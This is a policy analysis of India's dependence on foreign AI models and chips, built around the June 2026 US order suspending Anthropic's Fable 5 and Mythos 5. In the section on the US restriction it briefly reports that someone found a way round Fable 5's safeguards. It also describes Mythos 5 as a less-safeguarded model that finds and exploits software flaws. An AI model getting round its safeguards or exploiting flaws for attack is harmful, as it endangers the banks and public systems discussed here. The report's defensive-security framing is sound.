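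A preference for Indian models is easier to defend than a complete ban on foreign ones. Departments could choose Indian systems for speech and translation, where they would lose little, and run foreign open-weight models on isolated machines for software and cybersecurity until an Indian model performed as well. A complete ban might cover the open-weight models that Krishnan says the government already uses, if any are foreign and a critical department relies on them.

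## Supply evidence: foreign chips and the June 2026 limits on access to American models

The American limits of June 2026 covered two models from one company and lasted 18 days. Indian users lost little in that time, but they had no warning, and India's relations with the United States did not prevent the limits.

### What the US government restricted

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

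At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

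The order was an export control, a type of rule that the US government had mostly used for goods such as chips. Under American law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States, which is why nationality mattered more than location, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm on Friday (7:29 am on Saturday in India), less than five hours after the letter arrived.

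Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about Mythos 5 access for its foreign partners. Its announcement the next day that access to both models was restored did not mention those partners separately.

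That month, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at first, at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This got less attention in India, but it meant that two of the leading American suppliers were limiting their newest models at the same time.

### What Indian users lost

Users in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, lost access to a model that had been public for three days. Every other Claude model kept working, and Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

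Some accounts made the damage sound much worse. The website IndianYug wrote that startups built on Anthropic's service faced immediate disruption, but this could be true only of those that had moved to Fable 5 within three days of its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described a new deal between Anthropic and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, as "in limbo". The companies had announced on 11 June that TCS would train 50,000 employees on Claude under the deal. Analysts who spoke to Business Today (2026) expected no immediate disruption because most such partnerships were still training staff and running pilots, a view that fits the dates better. They added that many of these projects would rely on early access to advanced models, so a longer cut-off would have hurt.

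The more serious loss was in security. In April, One97 Communications (the parent of the payments app Paytm), Razorpay and Pine Labs had pressed Anthropic for access to an earlier version of Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). By late May, Infosys and TCS were testing sensitive financial and government software against Mythos in a secure environment, according to officials cited in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys wanted to write patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. The June order named only the two new models, so work on the earlier version could probably continue, but any Indian team hoping to move to Mythos 5 had to wait. The order came days after reports that Washington was "allowing" India access, according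 to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*.

### Which work could have moved

The table is a judgement based on the test results and the June reports.

| Work | Could it move? | Where to |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, translation, customer calls | yes | Indian models |
| Summaries, drafting, routine programming | yes | older Claude models, other American models, Chinese open-weight models |
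| Long, difficult programming jobs | partly | the same models, with more mistakes |
| Searching bank and government software for hidden flaws | only the easier part | the same models |

Several other models could handle routine work. Axios described the best Chinese open-weight models as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on. An Indian company could therefore have run a model of roughly that standard on servers in India, outside the US government's reach.

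Difficult programming work was harder to move to other models. A development project by a reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome stopped "in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it than Fable 5. This is one American case, but Indian programmers working on similar problems would have had the same trouble. Switching to Sarvam-105B would have made it worse, because that model did badly on independent programming tests.

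Anthropic found that many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that had led to the order. The company had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the order was unnecessary, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Indian banks could therefore have used Kimi for ordinary security checks, but they had no equal substitute for finding the flaws that a better-equipped attacker might find.

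June was also a mild test, because only one American company withdrew models, two in all, while the rest of the American industry stayed open to India. If Washington had restricted every advanced closed model, Indian users would have had to fall back on open-weight models, and most of the strong ones are Chinese or American. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that a second American supplier offers little protection, because the same government can restrict both.

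### India's assurance from Washington

Soon after the shutdown, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, raised the matter in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI and its supply chains. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, he reported an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". His description in The Tribune was slightly different: "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

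Neither version guarantees much. The first protects access that India already has but leaves the United States free to hold back the next model. The second depends on who counts as a trusted partner, which Washington decides. Krishnan was reporting a conversation and did not cite a written text. India had joined Pax Silica in February, four months before the order, but membership did not exempt its citizens. Open's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs the initiative, said the two countries were working on a structured framework for releasing advanced models. A published framework with a notice period would protect India's access better than the assurance does.

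Krishnan himself did not want India to rely on it. He said the country needs at least three or four trusted sources for a range of technologies. For AI models, those sources would have to be in different countries to protect India against an order like the one in June.

### What an Indian model depends on, layer by layer

Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) appeared six days after the order and pointed to India's dependence on foreign computing, software and platforms. The table shows who controls each layer beneath an Indian model such as Sarvam-105B.

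| Layer | Who controls it | If foreign supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the Indian developer | existing copies keep working |
| Research and data | researchers worldwide, who publish openly | past work stays available, new work might not |
| Hosting | mostly Indian companies for the Mission's GPUs; American clouds for many businesses | Indian data centres keep running |
| Software | Nvidia (CUDA); open-source projects (PyTorch) | installed copies keep working, without Nvidia's updates |
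| Networking | mainly Nvidia and Broadcom, both American | existing clusters keep working, new ones are hard to build |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, all American | installed chips keep working, with no new ones |
| Chip-making | TSMC in Taiwan, with Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory | no replacements |

India's position weakens towards the bottom of the table. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) finds that the country has "some distance to go" in chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking. One exception is electrical equipment, where Indian firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that large data centres use.

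Nvidia designs its GPUs, and TSMC manufactures the processors. For the most advanced chips, TSMC uses lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. American export rules can still apply to GPUs made in Taiwan because the GPUs contain American designs and technology. India therefore depends on several foreign companies for each GPU, and the United States can block the sale.

CUDA is Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free open-source toolkit that calls CUDA for them, so it is fairly easy to start a small job on an AMD chip instead. A large training run is harder to move because engineers tune parts of it by hand for one type of chip and have to rewrite and retest those parts for another. Switching to AMD would also leave India with an American supplier.

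Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, but Bhandari argues that American controls have left Chinese firms short of chips and chip-making equipment, so they are supplying their home market before others such as India.

### Why weights survive a cut-off and chips do not

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them to another server and run the model without contacting its developer. An Indian company can do this with a foreign open-weight model once it has downloaded the weights. Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control, so Indians could only send it requests.

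American law has also treated open-weight and closed-weight models differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, the first American attempt to control model weights, covered certain advanced models whose weights were closed. A future rule could stop American companies from publishing new weights, but it could not delete the copies already in India.

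GPUs break, and India cannot make replacements. If one in 20 failed each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), about 770 of every 1,000 would still work after five years. A cut-off would also stop deliveries, so the Mission could count only on chips already in Indian data centres. Some of its 45,000 GPUs may not have been delivered yet.

Even so, if chip sales stopped, India could probably still train one model the size of Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model on the chips it has installed. Assume that the model used 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Sarvam's released models, training would take 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At the rate Soket achieved with EKA-1, the run would need about 163 lakh GPU hours, slightly less than Sarvam's first six-month lease provided. This estimate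 leaves out experiments and failures, and larger runs are often less efficient. A halt in sales would do its damage later, as foreign developers moved to newer chips while Indian developers kept using the old ones.

### Current American chip rules

India does not appear to need a special American licence to buy advanced GPUs. A January 2025 rule would have put India in a middle tier of countries and allowed sales to it only under licence, but the US government withdrew the rule that May. Bhandari writes that Pax Silica had no licensing requirement as of March 2026.

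The Commerce Department's newest rule, announced on 16 November 2026, also leaves India out. It requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on to others (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also tightens controls on data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

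The rule could bring business to India. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) suggests that data-centre projects by Reliance, Adani and Tata may benefit if customers move away from Southeast Asia. The rule also complicates the government's idea of letting the Mission's providers rent idle GPUs to foreigners. It requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, to keep Chinese companies from training models on American chips outside China. An Indian provider that rented GPUs to the wrong customer could put its own chip supply at risk, and perhaps the country's.

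India's good position could also change quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the rule without the usual public consultation, and that it took effect on 19 November, three days after it was announced. Companies with sales under way got 90 days to obtain licences. The department could add India to the list in the same way.

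### India's plan for its own GPU

According to IndianYug, the government says that India will produce its own GPUs in three to five years through the India Semiconductor Mission, a separate programme. Counting from mid-2026, that means 2029 to 2031, after the five-year IndiaAI Mission ends. IndianYug is a weak source, and the claim doesn't specify how fast the GPUs would be.

"Its own" could also mean several things. An Indian team could design a GPU and have TSMC make it, as Nvidia does. India would then no longer depend on Nvidia, but it would still depend on Taiwan and on American chip-design software. Making the GPU in India is much further off. Tata Electronics' plant in Gujarat is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind the one TSMC uses for the H100. Bhandari takes Tata's memorandum with ASML as a sign that the industry is maturing, but signing a memorandum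 is a much smaller step than building a factory for advanced chips.

An Indian GPU would also need its own equivalent of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because developers would avoid a chip without good software even if it were fast and cheap. A modest inference chip that runs a few Indian models in government offices is a more realistic first product than a rival to Nvidia's best GPUs.

### Three positions on what India should control

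Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, wants the state to fund control of far more of the technology stack. The Next Web reports that he proposed a sovereign AI fund of Rs 50,000 crore a year and a Rs 2 lakh crore (Rs 2 trillion) credit guarantee for cloud infrastructure, hardware and semiconductors. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, also wants technological self-reliance, though he would use small and open models, including Chinese ones, in the meantime. Manoj Dhanda of Utho Cloud argues in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* that keeping all its data at home would not give India control over whether the technology works the next day.

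No country controls the full stack. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Money may not be the main constraint. Pai's Rs 50,000 crore fund is about 24 times the Mission's average yearly budget and almost five times its five-year outlay, although The Next Web writes that it would quadruple annual spending. The Mission has been slow to spend even the money it has. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, argues that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. Supporters of self-reliance can answer that chip industries take decades to build, so India has to start long before it needs one. That is a good argument for investing in chip design and factories now, but the investment wouldn't help a hospital that loses access next year.

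Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, takes nearly the opposite view. In 2024 he said that India should become the "use-case capital of the world" and not build "one more LLM". N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group, also favours applications, according to Outlook Business. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nilekani's and Chandrasekaran's companies sell AI services built partly on American models and Vembu's company competes with American software.

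After June, critics faulted Nilekani's argument because an application stops working if its model disappears. But most applications could switch to Opus 4.8 the same day, which supports his argument more than the critics allowed. HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to adopt model-agnostic* (2026) recommends building systems that can change models easily and include open-source ones. TCS already works with Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Using interchangeable models is a good approach for ordinary business software, but it depends on companies continuing to publish strong open weights, and India has little influence over whether American and Chinese companies do so.

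*Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, by the columnist Rajeev Srinivasan (2026), argues for a middle course in which India owns enough of each layer that no decision by Washington, Beijing or a Silicon Valley company can shut down its hospitals, courts or farm advice. Srinivasan wants India to have at least two credible models of its own and tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030.

"Enough" is so vague that officials could declare India had enough after buying any model and any number of chips. A fallback that nobody uses also tends to fail when it is needed. Srinivasan's demand for tested fallbacks addresses much of this. A hospital could switch off its foreign model for a working day, run an Indian or open-weight model on servers in India, and record which tasks stopped. The Mission's idle GPUs could run these drills cheaply. Chips remain the weak point, because spare GPUs can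 delay a shortage but do not give India a domestic supply.

The June evidence supports Srinivasan's position for most public services, because the models needed to keep them running already exist and can run in India. The support is weaker for bank security. A bank that switched from Mythos 5 to an open-weight model would still have a working tool, but an attacker with a better model might find flaws in the bank's software first.
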